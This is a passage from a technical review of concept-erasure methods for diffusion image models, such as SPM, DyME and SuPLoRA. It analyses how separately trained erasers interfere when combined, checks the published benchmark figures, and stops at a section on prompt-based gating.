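$$\min_{W^*}\sum_i\sum_{e\in T_i}\|W^*e-(W'+\Delta W_i)e\|^2+\lambda\sum_{e\in P}\|W^*e-We\|^2$$

$W'$ is the matrix after the first step, $\Delta W_i$ is the LoRA for target $i$, $T_i$ holds the embeddings for that target's prompts and $P$ holds embeddings to preserve. The fused matrix has to reproduce each LoRA's effect on its own target and the original model's behavior on everything in $P$. The problem leaves out each LoRA's side effects on the other targets, which a plain sum would keep.

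Lu and colleagues tested the fusion by erasing 100 celebrities and using a face classifier to check whether 100 others remained recognisable. With the unedited model, the classifier recognised 93.88% of the images of celebrities to keep. Combining the LoRAs by weighted average reduced this to 32.16%, while fusing them reduced it to 61.78%. Fusion erased less completely, with 18.70% of the images of erased celebrities still recognisable, against 0.08% for the average. The full method also concentrates training on the later denoising steps, where a face takes on its identity. With this method, the classifier recognised 84.56% of the images of celebrities to keep and 4.31% of those of erased celebrities.

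Averaging LoRAs shrinks what is particular to each adapter but leaves whatever they have in common at full strength. This is one likely reason the average did so much damage, since a hundred adapters for erasing celebrities probably have a lot in common. The result suggests that combining related erasers can be harmful, but it doesn't test SPM, which adds its terms without dividing by their number.

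Combining erasers avoids retraining, which matters more the longer retraining takes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, timed SPM and MACE on ten concepts with one A40 GPU. SPM took about 20 hours to train, while MACE took about nine minutes to prepare its data and train. At MACE's speed, it is practical for a developer to retrain from scratch for a different list of concepts.

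### Why erasers in a sum still interact

The problem already appears with two erasers in two dimensions. Suppose a layer passes its input through unchanged, and each eraser subtracts the part of the input that lies along its own direction. The first eraser's direction is $a=(1,0)$ and the second's is $b=(0.6,0.8)$. Each works perfectly on its own, since the first turns input $a$ into $(0,0)$ and the second does the same to input $b$.

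With both running, input $a$ gives the first eraser a reading of 1 and the second a reading of 0.6. The first subtracts $(1,0)$ and the second subtracts $(0.36,0.48)$, which leaves $(-0.36,-0.48)$. Together they subtract more than is needed to remove the target. This need not hurt erasure, because the excess pushes the output past the surrogate and away from the target, as a large $\eta$ does in training.

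The harmless input $(0,1)$ fares worse. The first eraser reads 0 and does nothing, but the second reads 0.8 and leaves $(-0.48,0.36)$, so the second does all the damage. A longer list therefore harms other images even when no two erasers overlap, because at least one eraser is more likely to respond to a given prompt.

The same example shows what the alternatives to a plain sum would do. The table's results for MACE's fusion are calculated with equal weights on the two targets and the harmless input.

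| Input | Ideal output | Plain sum | Equal average | MACE's fusion | Joint projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $(1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(-0.36,-0.48)$ | $(0.32,-0.24)$ | $(0,-0.24)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Target $(0.6,0.8)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(-0.6,0)$ | $(0,0.4)$ | $(0,0.4)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Harmless $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(-0.48,0.36)$ | $(-0.24,0.68)$ | $(0,0.68)$ | $(0,0)$ |

Joint projection, in the last column, is the approach used in AdaVD (Wang and colleagues), which needs no training. AdaVD works on the value vectors in cross-attention. It builds a set of perpendicular directions that together cover all the targets, then subtracts the input's component along each direction, so any overlap between targets is subtracted only once. A plain sum would subtract a character twice if two erasers covered it. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of model and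 allows for targets whose directions coincide.

Projection erases the harmless input here only because $a$ and $b$ span the whole plane. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two targets span only two, and projection leaves anything perpendicular to both unchanged. But the directions depend on the whole set of targets, so the program has to recompute them whenever the set changes.

*GRACE* (2026) keeps the adapters separate and gives each one less weight the more it overlaps with others active in the same layer at the same denoising step. When each target has a single direction, it measures overlap as the square of the cosine similarity, which is 0.36 for $a$ and $b$. Running both erasers in the example at a strength of about 0.74 would cancel the overshoot along $a$, but the output would still be $(0,-0.35)$ because lower weights reduce the sideways push without removing it.

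In a single layer, adding a second eraser preserves the first one's effect on its target only if the second regulator outputs zero for that target. Orthogonality in parameter space is a weaker condition and does not guarantee this. *Z-Erase* (2026) merges its LoRAs linearly and argues that they stay relatively orthogonal in parameter space. For rank-one erasers, such orthogonality means $(v_{sig,1}\cdot v_{sig,2})(v_{reg,1}\cdot v_{reg,2})=0$, which holds whenever the signals are perpendicular, even if the regulators are identical. With identical regulators, any prompt that activates one eraser would also activate the other.

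Overlap also determines how fast side effects grow with the number of erasers. If twenty erasers each shift an unrelated input by 0.1, the shifts add up to 2 when they all point the same way, but only about 0.45 when they are mutually perpendicular. Erasers for similar characters are probably closer to the first case, because they steer the model away from similar pictures and, when the empty prompt is the surrogate, towards the same target.

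### One, two and three characters

Lyu and colleagues' main test of combining erasers uses similar characters. They chose Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu from the concepts closest to Snoopy in CLIP's vocabulary. They erased Snoopy alone, Snoopy with Mickey, and Snoopy with both Mickey and SpongeBob, and compared the results with those of ESD, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia. For each concept, they filled in 80 prompt templates and generated 10 images per template. They left Pikachu, "dog" and a randomly chosen word, "legislator", unerased for comparison.

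The table gives the FID (lower is better) for one, two and three targets. The last column gives the FID against photographs, which is 13.24 for the unedited model.

| | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 72.18 / 114.25 / 137.23 | 45.94 / 51.05 / 50.77 | 55.18 / 64.74 / 73.96 | 13.68 / 13.69 / 13.46 |
| Concept Ablation | 71.22 / 105.43 / 102.79 | 96.36 / 79.40 / 67.43 | 55.74 / 56.17 / 55.72 | 15.42 / 15.28 / 15.50 |
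| Selective Amnesia | 42.95 / 129.52 / 167.79 | 75.72 / 137.91 / 183.26 | 47.42 / 151.94 / 185.29 | 16.84 / 17.67 / 18.32 |
| SPM | 18.61 / 26.69 / 33.19 | 10.11 / 13.45 / 14.69 | 7.40 / 16.03 / 20.66 | 13.24 / 13.26 / 13.26 |

SPM changes images of untargeted concepts far less than its rivals do. Measured by FID, its images of legislators with three erasers running differ from the originals less than half as much as any rival's do with one target erased. The methods differ less in whether Pikachu stays recognisable. His CLIP score is 72.60 in the unedited model and, with three targets erased, 71.48 under SPM, 71.77 under Selective Amnesia and 69.36 under Concept Ablation. Only ESD falls far behind, at 53.53, and CLIP no longer matches 44% of its Pikachu images to the name. Since Pikachu's CLIP score hardly moves under three SPMs and his FID stays fairly low, they probably change mostly details,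 such as pose or background.

Still, the side effects grow with each added eraser. Going from one eraser to three raises the FID by 78% for Pikachu and nearly triples it for legislators. The first claim holds only if concepts that weren't erased change hardly more than they did with one eraser. On these figures SPM doesn't meet that standard, although the FID was low to begin with. The flat COCO score offers little reassurance because it can miss local damage.

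The test provides limited evidence about adding erasers together. SPM's gate, Facilitated Transport, was active in every SPM run, so the figures don't measure a plain sum at full strength. Each rival method fine-tunes a single model on the whole list, so none of them combines separate erasers. Isolating the effect of composing would require comparing three separate SPMs, used together, with one SPM trained on all three characters, a comparison Lyu and colleagues don't report.

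Wang and colleagues repeated the test with SPM's default settings and found the same trend at higher FID values. Pikachu's FID rose steadily from 23.89 to 31.77 to 39.83, and the FID for legislators rose from 18.26 to 23.69 to 25.31. MACE did much more damage in this test, with an FID of 99.68 for Pikachu after three targets. AdaVD's FID for Pikachu rose only from 5.79 to 6.85, so side effects don't have to grow much as targets are added. Projection may not be the only reason for this result, because AdaVD also adjusts its strength for each word of the prompt.

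Other comparisons place SPM somewhere in the middle. Li, Wang and colleagues tested SPEED with the same templates. When the number of targets increased from one to three, Pikachu's FID rose by 4.59 points with SPEED and 10.14 with UCE. SPM's rise in the rerun by Wang and colleagues was about 16. *DuMo* (2025) repeated the character test with LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between two images. It rates SPM as the best earlier method at retaining other concepts, but reports that its own method erases Snoopy more thoroughly.

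### How thoroughly the targets disappear

Preserving Pikachu is easier for an eraser that does little to Snoopy, so the bystander scores need to be read alongside the target scores. The next table gives the CLIP error rate in per cent, where higher means better erasure. It lists Snoopy's rate with one, two and three targets, and Mickey's with two and three.

| | Snoopy | Mickey | SpongeBob |
|---|---|---|---|
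| ESD | 77.62 / 67.00 / 60.38 | 83.12 / 80.25 | 85.88 |
| Concept Ablation | 5.50 / 4.00 / 1.12 | 14.00 / 23.12 | 15.38 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.25 / 10.75 / 15.25 | 51.12 / 61.88 | 49.88 |
| SPM | 20.12 / 20.62 / 25.75 | 39.50 / 44.50 | 41.87 |

Adding other erasers doesn't bring any target back. SPM's erasure rate for Snoopy even rises slightly, while ESD's falls as its list of targets grows. But SPM's Snoopy eraser is weak to begin with, with a rate of only 20.12% on its own. With all three erasers running, CLIP still matched about three in four Snoopy images to Snoopy, and more than half of the images of Mickey and SpongeBob to their names. Lyu and colleagues were satisfied with their samples, but Wang and colleagues could still see Snoopy's ears and overall shape in theirs.

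The scores for Mickey suggest a stronger interaction, which Lyu and colleagues don't discuss. In a separate experiment, Mickey's eraser alone lowered the CLIP score from 71.94 to 63.04, with an error rate of 13.50%. With Snoopy's eraser added, the score was 52.04 and the error rate 39.50%. Taken at face value, Snoopy's eraser did about as much to remove Mickey as Mickey's own, which is a large case of the overshoot in the two-vector example.

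The size of this effect is open to doubt. With the gate switched off, Mickey's eraser alone scored 53.67, close to the result for the pair. The gate's formula opens it fully for any prompt that contains the target's name, so switching it off should have made almost no difference here. The figure of 63.04 may therefore reflect some other difference in settings. Comparing scores within the main test is safer. There, adding SpongeBob's eraser lowered Snoopy's score from 55.11 to 53.72 and Mickey's from 52.04 to 50.50. These shifts are small and come from a single random seed, but both are in the direction that overlapping erasers would produce.

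Erasers for narrower targets seem to interact less. Lyu and colleagues also erased two paintings that the model had memorised, Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They used SSCD, a copy-detection score, to measure how closely the new images resembled the originals. The two paintings scored 0.04 and 0.09 when each was erased alone, and 0.07 and 0.08 when both erasers were used together. Among paintings that were not erased, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* stayed at 0.98 with both erasers, while Monet's *Water Lilies* fell to 0.89, from 0.91 and 0.94 with one eraser. This is close to the independence that the first claim describes, though only for two erasers.

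### Twenty characters and mixed targets

For longer lists of concepts, Lyu and colleagues show sample images rather than scores. They erased twenty Disney characters step by step and showed how other images changed along the way. With ESD, different prompts ended up producing much the same empty background, while the images made with twenty SPMs kept their subjects.

Such samples show that twenty related erasers can run together without the model collapsing, which the arithmetic of overlapping directions did not guarantee. They also show how ESD fails, which a single FID score would not. They can't show how often an SPM image goes wrong, and Lyu and colleagues give no scores for how well the twenty characters were erased. Later papers may not fill this gap. Li, Liang and colleagues tested several methods on 50 celebrities at once, but their table has no result for SPM.

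Lyu and colleagues' other samples combine different kinds of target. One pairs Van Gogh's style with cats, and another pairs "comic" with Snoopy. When prompted for a comic of Snoopy sailing out of the sea, the unedited model draws a page of several panels. With "comic" erased, it draws a single panel in which Snoopy still looks like a cartoon. With both erased, only the sailing is left. The two erasers evidently remove different things from this prompt. However, a style and an object probably overlap less than two cartoon characters do, so this result is weak evidence that erasers for longer lists of similar targets can be combined.

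Li, Liang and colleagues tried a similar mixture, a deer in the style of Van Gogh. SPM removed the style but left the deer, while MACE removed both but badly damaged airplanes and Monet's style. The researchers also tested erasers for dogs, trucks, deer and Van Gogh on prompts that combined ten kinds of object with three artists. They don't make clear whether the four erasers ran together. A classifier still recognised the erased objects in 61.33% of SPM's images, compared with 89.33% for the unedited model and none for MACE. For the styles to be kept, SPM's CLIP score was 28.28, close to the unedited model's 29.56, and MACE's was 21.46.

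When Li, Liang and colleagues used SPM to erase one object class at a time, the classifier still recognised the target in 95% of images on average, so combining erasers is probably not why the deer remained in the images.

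## Interference between erasers and how training can reduce it

A library of erasers may cover hundreds of concepts, but a single prompt requires erasing very few of them. The erasure scope is all the concepts a developer has an eraser for, and the erasure subset is those the model has to suppress in a given image.

Suppose a company keeps erasers for 60 Disney characters. The scope is then 60, and the subset is the number of erasers a given prompt needs. The subset is one for "Simba on a beach", two if Mickey Mouse is added, and zero for "a lion on a beach". A prompt for a crowd of Disney characters could need all 60. If every eraser runs on every prompt, the image of the ordinary lion gets 60 unnecessary corrections. If only the needed erasers run, it gets none, and the company can add erasers for more characters without affecting it. A large scope is therefore harmless as long as something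 selects the right erasers, but a large subset is harder to handle because several erasers have to run at once.

### What happened to SPM as the scope grew

The 2025 paper on DyME, which trains one LoRA per concept, tested how the number of erased concepts affects the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tests erased 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 100 animal and object classes in CIFAR-100, a standard dataset, and each prompt named only one target. The table averages the results for beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images in which a CLIP classifier still found the target, and the second is the percentage of images of other classes that it still recognised.

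| Scope | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 13.6 / 67.1 | 5.9 / 35.5 | 2.5 / 10.8 | 0.8 / 5.2 |
| MACE | 8.0 / 78.3 | 8.8 / 46.6 | 8.5 / 38.2 | 3.1 / 14.7 |
| SPM | 14.7 / 87.3 | 14.6 / 88.1 | 22.2 / 84.9 | 47.6 / 90.1 |

The figures for the unedited model are 96.8 and 90.5. When the list of concepts is long, ESD and MACE erase almost everything, including what they should keep. By contrast, when SPM has twenty concepts to erase, other classes stay as recognisable as in the unedited model, but the targets reappear in nearly half the images.

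The return of an erased target would refute the claim that erasers can be combined. Lyu and colleagues presented going from zero to twenty targets as a main ability of SPM, based on sample images, and these measurements contradict that. The cause is less clear. Twenty corrections added at full strength should disturb other classes more than five do, but here they disturbed them less. It seems more likely that the erasers became weaker than that they interfered with each other. That would happen if the rerun averaged the SPMs or if SPM's gate reduced their strength. The DyME paper says that it trained its baselines with their default settings, but this doesn't establish how the twenty SPMs were run together.

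### How DyME trains its erasers

*DyME* runs only the adapters in the subset, but it reports that separately trained adapters interfere when several run at once, especially when their concepts are related. This is plausible given a result from *LILAC* (2026), which examined independently trained adapters that teach a model to draw particular people. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular, the average overlap between two adapters was 0.106, about five times the 0.020 found for random adapters of the same size. *Z-Erase* relies on adapters being nearly perpendicular, which is therefore not a safe assumption, and its main experiments don't test it because they erase one concept at a time.

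DyME trains all its adapters together with a loss in three parts:

$$L=L_{rec}+\lambda_1L_{aware}+\lambda_2L_{agnostic}$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{rec}$ erases the target concept by pulling its image towards a neutral substitute. The other two losses are meant to make the adapters' effects perpendicular. The input-aware loss compares how two adapters change the cross-attention output on training prompts. The input-agnostic loss uses only the adapters' weights, so the separation should also hold for prompts outside the training set.

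The weight condition comes from a short theorem. Suppose the adapters change only the value matrix $W_v$ and the output matrix $W_o$ that follows it in cross-attention. The attention map depends on the query and key matrices, which stay fixed. Adapter $i$ then shifts the layer's output by $M_iXA$, where $X$ holds the prompt's embeddings, $A$ is the attention map, and

$$M_i=W_o\,\Delta W_{v,i}+\Delta W_{o,i}\,W_v+\Delta W_{o,i}\,\Delta W_{v,i}$$

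This is what remains when the original product $W_oW_v$ is subtracted from the edited one. The theorem states that two adapters shift the output in perpendicular directions for every prompt if

$$M_i^TM_j+M_j^TM_i=0$$

To see why, take one column $y$ of $XA$, the mixture of token embeddings that a single image position receives. The two shifts there are $M_iy$ and $M_jy$, and their dot product is $y^TM_i^TM_jy$. Transposing this product leaves it unchanged because it is a single number, but under the condition transposing also flips its sign, so the dot product must be zero.

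The proof needs both adapters to receive the same $y$. The theorem as stated allows them different image features, and then it fails. Let $M_1$ leave its input unchanged and let $M_2$ turn it by a right angle:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The pair meets the condition. For the shared input $(1,0)$, the shifts are $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, which are perpendicular. But if the second adapter receives $(0,1)$ while the first still receives $(1,0)$, both shifts are $(1,0)$. DyME runs each adapter in its own pass through the network, so the features start to differ after the first layer that the adapters change, and the condition no longer guarantees perpendicular shifts in later layers.

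### Do the printed losses match their aim?

Neither orthogonality loss exactly matches its description in the text. The input-aware loss should be lowest when two shifts are perpendicular. As printed, it is lowest when they are opposed, so training would keep pushing two adapters apart after they had reached a right angle. Opposed shifts of equal size cancel when averaged, which would undo the erasure. Using many erasers limits the problem, because the average cosine similarity between twenty vectors cannot fall below $-1/19$, or about $-0.05$, although individual pairs could still end up opposed.

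The input-agnostic loss has a sign problem:

$$L_{agnostic}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left\|\tfrac12\left(M_i^TM_j+M_j^TM_i\right)\right\|_F^2$$

The expression inside the norm should be zero, but with the minus sign in front and a positive weight $\lambda_2$, minimising the loss makes it as large as possible. A version of the paper marked as under review has the same sign. The developers promised to release their code after submission, and the code would show which sign they used.

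Their results suggest a misprint. Adding the input-agnostic loss to the input-aware one reduced the share of images that still contained a target from 8.5% to 2.0%, which would be unlikely if the added loss made the adapters interfere more with each other. If so, anyone who implements the formulas as printed will train with a different loss from the one behind these results.

### Averaging the predictions

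At each denoising step, DyME computes a guided prediction with each active adapter and averages the results. Five active adapters therefore need about five times as much computation as one, whereas SPM applies all its corrections in a single pass.

It is hard to see why perpendicular corrections should suit this procedure. In a simple linear model, averaging two perpendicular corrections halves each of them, while any part that two corrections share is kept. Orthogonality only prevents them from cancelling out. The theorem therefore doesn't explain DyME's success, although the network is not linear and the extra losses may change the size of each correction as well as its direction.

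Evidence from outside erasure also counts against the simple explanation, because it shows that orthogonal adapters don't necessarily work well together. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced merged adapters to be strictly orthogonal while the model was running. This neither separated the concepts better nor made them easier to combine, and some images were worse than with direct merging. Those adapters add content to pictures, so the result may not carry over to erasers.

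### Several targets in one prompt

The main test of DyME puts two to five targets into a prompt such as "a photo of the beaver, dolphin, and otter". An image fails if the classifier detects any target. The table gives the percentage of images that fail on CIFAR-100, with a scope of five for the baselines.

| Targets in the prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
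| MACE | 12.0 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| SPM | 32.5 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| DyME without orthogonality | 40.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| DyME | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

DyME performs far better than the other methods, and training with the orthogonality losses accounts for nearly all of its lead. MACE ranks second, but it also erases much of what it should keep. With two targets, its images of other classes passed the preservation test 27.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the unedited model.

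Much of the apparent interference between SPM's erasers arises because an image counts as a failure if any target survives, so prompts with more targets have more chances to fail. With the same scope of five and one target per prompt, SPM left beavers in 11% of images, dolphins in 17%, otters in 15%, seals in 14% and whales in 16.5%. If the erasers failed independently at those rates, at least one animal would survive in about 26%, 37%, 46% and 55% of images with two, three, four and five targets. The measured rates are 32.5%, 36%, 60% and 53%. Assuming that both tests used the same animals, SPM's erasers did little worse on prompts with several targets than their separate failure rates predict.

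The same calculation makes DyME's result look odd. With one target per prompt, its adapters left dolphins in 13% of images and whales in 22%. If failures were independent, at least one of the five animals would remain in about 37% of images, but the measured rate is 6%. DyME's erasers apparently work much better together than alone. Averaging several predictions may suppress the named subjects in general, or it may produce pictures that are hard for CLIP to classify, and either would count as successful erasure here.

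Results on a second dataset, Imagenette, cast more doubt on overlap as the main cause of failure. Its ten classes, including a fish, a cassette player and a church, are easily distinguished, so their erasers should overlap less than those for five aquatic mammals. Yet DyME without orthogonality did worse on Imagenette than on the mammals, leaving a target in 53% to 76.5% of images. The full method left a target in 2% to 4.5%.

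The baselines' results on Imagenette need checking before anyone relies on them. For four and five targets, the failure rates of MACE, SPM and SalUn (a fine-tuning method) are identical to those in the paper's table for cartoon and film characters. For example, SPM's rates are 14.0% and 16.5% in both tables. Six exact matches across two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to be coincidental, so at least one table probably contains copied figures.

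### Which part of DyME does the work?

DyME's developers removed or replaced its parts in turn, using CIFAR-100 prompts with two targets.

| Training losses | How the adapters run | Images with a target, % |
|---|---|---|
| Both orthogonality losses | Averaged predictions | 2.0 |
| Input-aware only | Averaged predictions | 8.5 |
| Input-agnostic only | Averaged predictions | 34.5 |
| Neither | Averaged predictions | 40.0 |
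| Perpendicular $B$ matrices | Averaged predictions | 19.0 |
| Both orthogonality losses | Merging or switching | 53.25 |

The input-aware loss contributes most of the gain from orthogonality. The row with perpendicular $B$ matrices shows results for a simpler rule from an earlier method, Orthogonal Adaptation, which requires $B_i^TB_j=0$ for each pair of adapters. This rule halves the failures compared with no constraint but adds nothing when the input-aware loss is already in use.

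The paper's own table suggests that averaging contributes more than orthogonality, which the paper calls the largest single contributor. Removing both orthogonality losses raised the failure rate to 40%, while replacing the averaging raised it to 53.25%, even though the adapters were still trained with both losses. The 53.25% is the mean of two alternatives, one that merges the adapters into a single set of weights and one that switches between them during generation, so it doesn't show how badly merging did by itself. The result suggests that adapters trained this way cannot simply be added together like SPMs.

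### From one character to a whole brand

Rights holders tend to object to a whole family of characters. DyME introduces ErasureBench-H to test such requests. The benchmark groups 300 characters into 73 series and 27 brands. For example, Simba and Timon belong to *The Lion King*, which belongs to Disney. A request to erase a series or brand activates the adapter of every character in it, up to 62 at once. The paper sorts the groups by size and counts an image as a failure if it shows any character from the group.

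| Images with a target, % | Small series | Medium series | Large series | Small brands | Medium brands | Large brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 86.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| MACE | 11.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| SPM | 43.0 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 43.0 | 23.0 | 60.5 |
| DyME | 4.5 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 24.5 | 51.0 |

For single characters, DyME left the target in 7.5% of images and SPM in 27%. DyME's lead shrank as the group grew, and on medium brands SPM did slightly better. On large brands, DyME drew a forbidden character in 51% of images. Averaging the adapters may be responsible, since with 62 active, each supplies only 1/62 of the prediction.

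DyME nevertheless has the best overall score for large brands, 13.01 against 4.87 for MACE, although MACE left a target in only 4.5% of images. The overall score is the harmonic mean of erasure and preservation, and preservation on large brands is very low for every method. An image of another brand counts as preserved only if CLIP's top five labels all belong to that brand, and even the unedited model passes in just 7.5% of cases. DyME also gets 7.5%, while MACE gets 2.5%. Because preservation is so low, this five-point difference outweighs MACE's 46.5-point lead in erasure. A company that needs Disney's characters gone would reasonably prefer MACE, if it could accept the damage MACE does elsewhere.

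### Preservation by construction

DyME's preservation score equals the unedited model's in every comparison. For CIFAR-100 prompts with two to five concepts, both score 70.5, 64.0, 37.5 and 25.5, as does the variant without orthogonality. The test prompts for preservation contain no target, so no adapter runs and the unedited model generates the image. The scores therefore confirm that DyME's adapters can be left out, but don't measure how the adapters affect other content when they are running.

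A better test would use prompts that name both a concept to erase and one to keep. Given a prompt for Mickey Mouse beside a golden retriever, the model should leave out Mickey and still draw the dog. Side effects should appear in these images because each active adapter affects the whole image.

DyME's tests also assumed that the correct adapters were known. The prompts used the template "a photo of the" followed by the targets, which made the subset easy to identify. This is harder with real prompts, and a system would have to infer the subset automatically. Any mistake in choosing adapters would lower both scores.

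If SPM's erasers also ran only on prompts that name a target, SPM would keep the unedited model's preservation score. Assuming its erasure rate stayed the same, its harmonic mean would rise from 63.8 to 69.0 for two targets and from 30.0 to 33.1 for five. DyME would still score higher, at 82.0 and 40.1, but its lead would be about 30% smaller than in the published results and would come entirely from better erasure.

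The reported insensitivity to scope has a similar explanation. The paper gives one set of single-target results for DyME and uses it for all four scopes from 5 to 20. Only one adapter runs on each of those prompts, so the others on disk have no effect when the image is generated. But training does depend on scope, because each adapter has to stay orthogonal to all the others. An otter eraser trained alongside nineteen adapters therefore differs from one trained alongside four, and the reused results cannot show how much better or worse it performs.

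### Adding a concept later

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that removal requests typically arrive one after another, and defines continual unlearning as removing each concept when its request comes in. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning requires another round of training for every new target. SPM was meant to avoid this, since a new eraser needs no knowledge of the old ones.

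DyME loses part of that advantage because its orthogonality losses compare pairs of adapters, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty adapters form 190 pairs, and one adapter for each of the 300 characters in ErasureBench-H would form 44,850. Training samples 50 pairs at each update to limit computation, so comparing every pair once would take at least 897 updates.

A developer could add a 301st character without starting again by freezing the 300 existing adapters and training only the new one, comparing it with each of them. Whoever trains the new adapter would need all the old files, and only the new adapter could be adjusted to reduce interference. DyME's experiments don't test this procedure, nor do they test erasers that two people train independently and then exchange, which SPM's proposed library requires.

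Assigning directions in advance would let developers train erasers independently, without seeing each other's. Orthogonal Adaptation does this for adapters that add new concepts to a model, by drawing each adapter's directions from a shared orthogonal basis. However, according to *SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026), freezing the directions limits how well an adapter can express its concept. The size of a layer also limits how many adapters it can hold. A layer with 320 outputs has room for only 40 rank-8 adapters whose $B$ matrices are strictly perpendicular, and 300 such adapters would need 2,400 dimensions. The same layer could hold 320 rank-one erasers like SPM's.

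*LILAC* avoids interference by running at most one adapter per pass, so adapters are never summed. DyME's averaging also gives each adapter its own pass, which may be one reason it works better than merging.

### Sharing one eraser among related concepts

Erasers for related concepts could also share parameters from the start. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* does this with a method called SuPLoRA. A language model groups the targets under broader concepts, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and each group gets a single LoRA. Training suppresses attention to the targets' words, as in MACE, while an ordinary denoising loss on the parts of the image without a target protects everything else.

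Erasing many members of a group tends to degrade a model's images of the whole group. After fifty celebrities are erased, for example, a model may draw people badly because the erasers have also suppressed features that all faces share. SuPLoRA counters this by limiting, before training, which inputs the eraser can respond to. To protect the group "bird", it finds the main directions in the text embeddings of descriptions of "bird" and fills the LoRA's input matrix $A$ with directions perpendicular to them. It then freezes $A$ and trains only $B$.

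For example, suppose "bird" has the embedding $(1,0,0)$, "macaw" has $(0.8,0.6,0)$, and $A$ is the single row $(0,1,0)$. Multiplying $A$ by the embedding gives 0 for "bird" and 0.6 for "macaw", so the eraser can act only on what distinguishes a macaw from birds in general. Training $B$ alone cannot change this. If full training would change the weights by $\Delta W$, training only $B$ changes them by $\Delta W A^TA$, which gives zero when multiplied by the "bird" embedding.

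DyME is designed to make two erasers change the output in different directions when both respond to an input, while SuPLoRA prevents an eraser from responding to a protected input at all. Within a single layer, SuPLoRA's protection is stronger. But SuPLoRA then fuses the groups' adapters into one weight matrix using MACE's least-squares procedure, which balances several errors and doesn't keep the response to protected inputs at exactly zero.

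The test erased 64 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once: 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four concepts related to pornography. The model was supposed to keep its ability to generate another 100 objects and 100 celebrities. The table gives the percentage of images in which classifiers still recognised the concept.

| | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Kept celebrities | Kept objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
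| UCE | 9.87 | 7.81 | 73.62 | 47.87 |
| MACE | 6.25 | 9.17 | 78.50 | 50.63 |
| SPM | 10.00 | 65.00 | 78.50 | 63.50 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.50 | 4.17 | 83.38 | 65.00 |

SuPLoRA has the best balance of the four, but its lead over SPM on kept objects is uncertain because the paper's ablation gives 61.50% for the same measure. That figure would put SuPLoRA behind SPM.

SPM erased celebrities but had no visible effect on objects; the classifier recognised the erased objects slightly more often than the kept ones. Undertraining may explain this. The paper gives SPM's training time as 20 minutes, but at the 1.2 hours per concept that Lyu and colleagues report, 64 erasers would take about 77 hours. The 38 hours given for ESD are consistent with a full run over the list. Unless the SPM time refers to something else, its erasers had only a small fraction of their usual training, so the 65% is poor evidence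 about how SPMs combine.

The paper also shows sample images in which the model can no longer draw a coherent person or bird after SPM or MACE has erased 30 concepts of that kind. The methods differ much less in the paper's scores. When CLIP compared images with the names of the broader concepts, SPM scored 26.00 and SuPLoRA 26.09.

Much of SuPLoRA's benefit comes from freezing $A$, a simpler change than the theory describes. Freezing limits the inputs the eraser can respond to, which reduces damage even when $A$ is random. The score for the broader concepts rose from 25.19 with an ordinary LoRA to 26.08 with a random, frozen $A$, and only to 26.21 with carefully chosen directions. The careful choice made more difference for kept celebrities, where the three results were 79.12%, 81.12% and 83.38%.

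Grouping mainly saves space. The adapters' parameters took up 7.11 megabytes with grouping and 28.5 with a separate adapter for each concept. Grouping improved the images only slightly: erased concepts were recognised in 5.83% of them, compared with 6.04% for separate adapters, and kept concepts in 72.94%, compared with 72.50%. In the main comparison, which counts storage differently, SuPLoRA needs 154 megabytes and MACE 198.

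In exchange, users lose the ability to switch concepts on and off. If a company acquires a licence for one character, it has to retrain the adapter for that character's group and fuse all the groups again. The method may also suppress concepts less when a group's members have little in common, because it relies on a shared broader concept. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng et al., 2026) reports that its method can remove up to five times as many concepts as the best baseline at acceptable image quality, so SuPLoRA has strong competition for erasing long, fixed lists. For a library of separate erasers, SuPLoRA's ungrouped version is more interesting, because it performs almost as well and could keep each concept in its own file. However, the experiments fuse the adapters before generating any images, so they don't test how the adapters would behave as separate plug-ins.

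## Setting an eraser's strength from the prompt

DyME was tested with the right adapters already supplied for each prompt, but a public service has to choose them from whatever the user types. It can use a router, which turns each eraser on or off, or a gate, which sets how strongly each eraser acts, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Some gates also vary the strength across the image, so that an eraser acts mainly where the target appears. A filter instead blocks the prompt, so the model generates no image.

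A false alarm does less harm with a gate than with a filter. If a filter mistakes a harmless prompt for a forbidden one, the user gets no picture. If a gate opens on the same prompt, the user gets an altered picture, which may be hard to tell from the original. A missed target does the same harm with either, because the model draws it.

Lyu and colleagues describe the filters that companies already use, from keyword lists to the language models that classify and rewrite prompts for OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Keyword lists miss prompts that imply something without naming it. The language models are expensive to reproduce and depend on closed services. An operator can use SPM alongside any of these filters by running the filter first and then applying gated erasers to the prompts that pass.

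### How Facilitated Transport sets the strength

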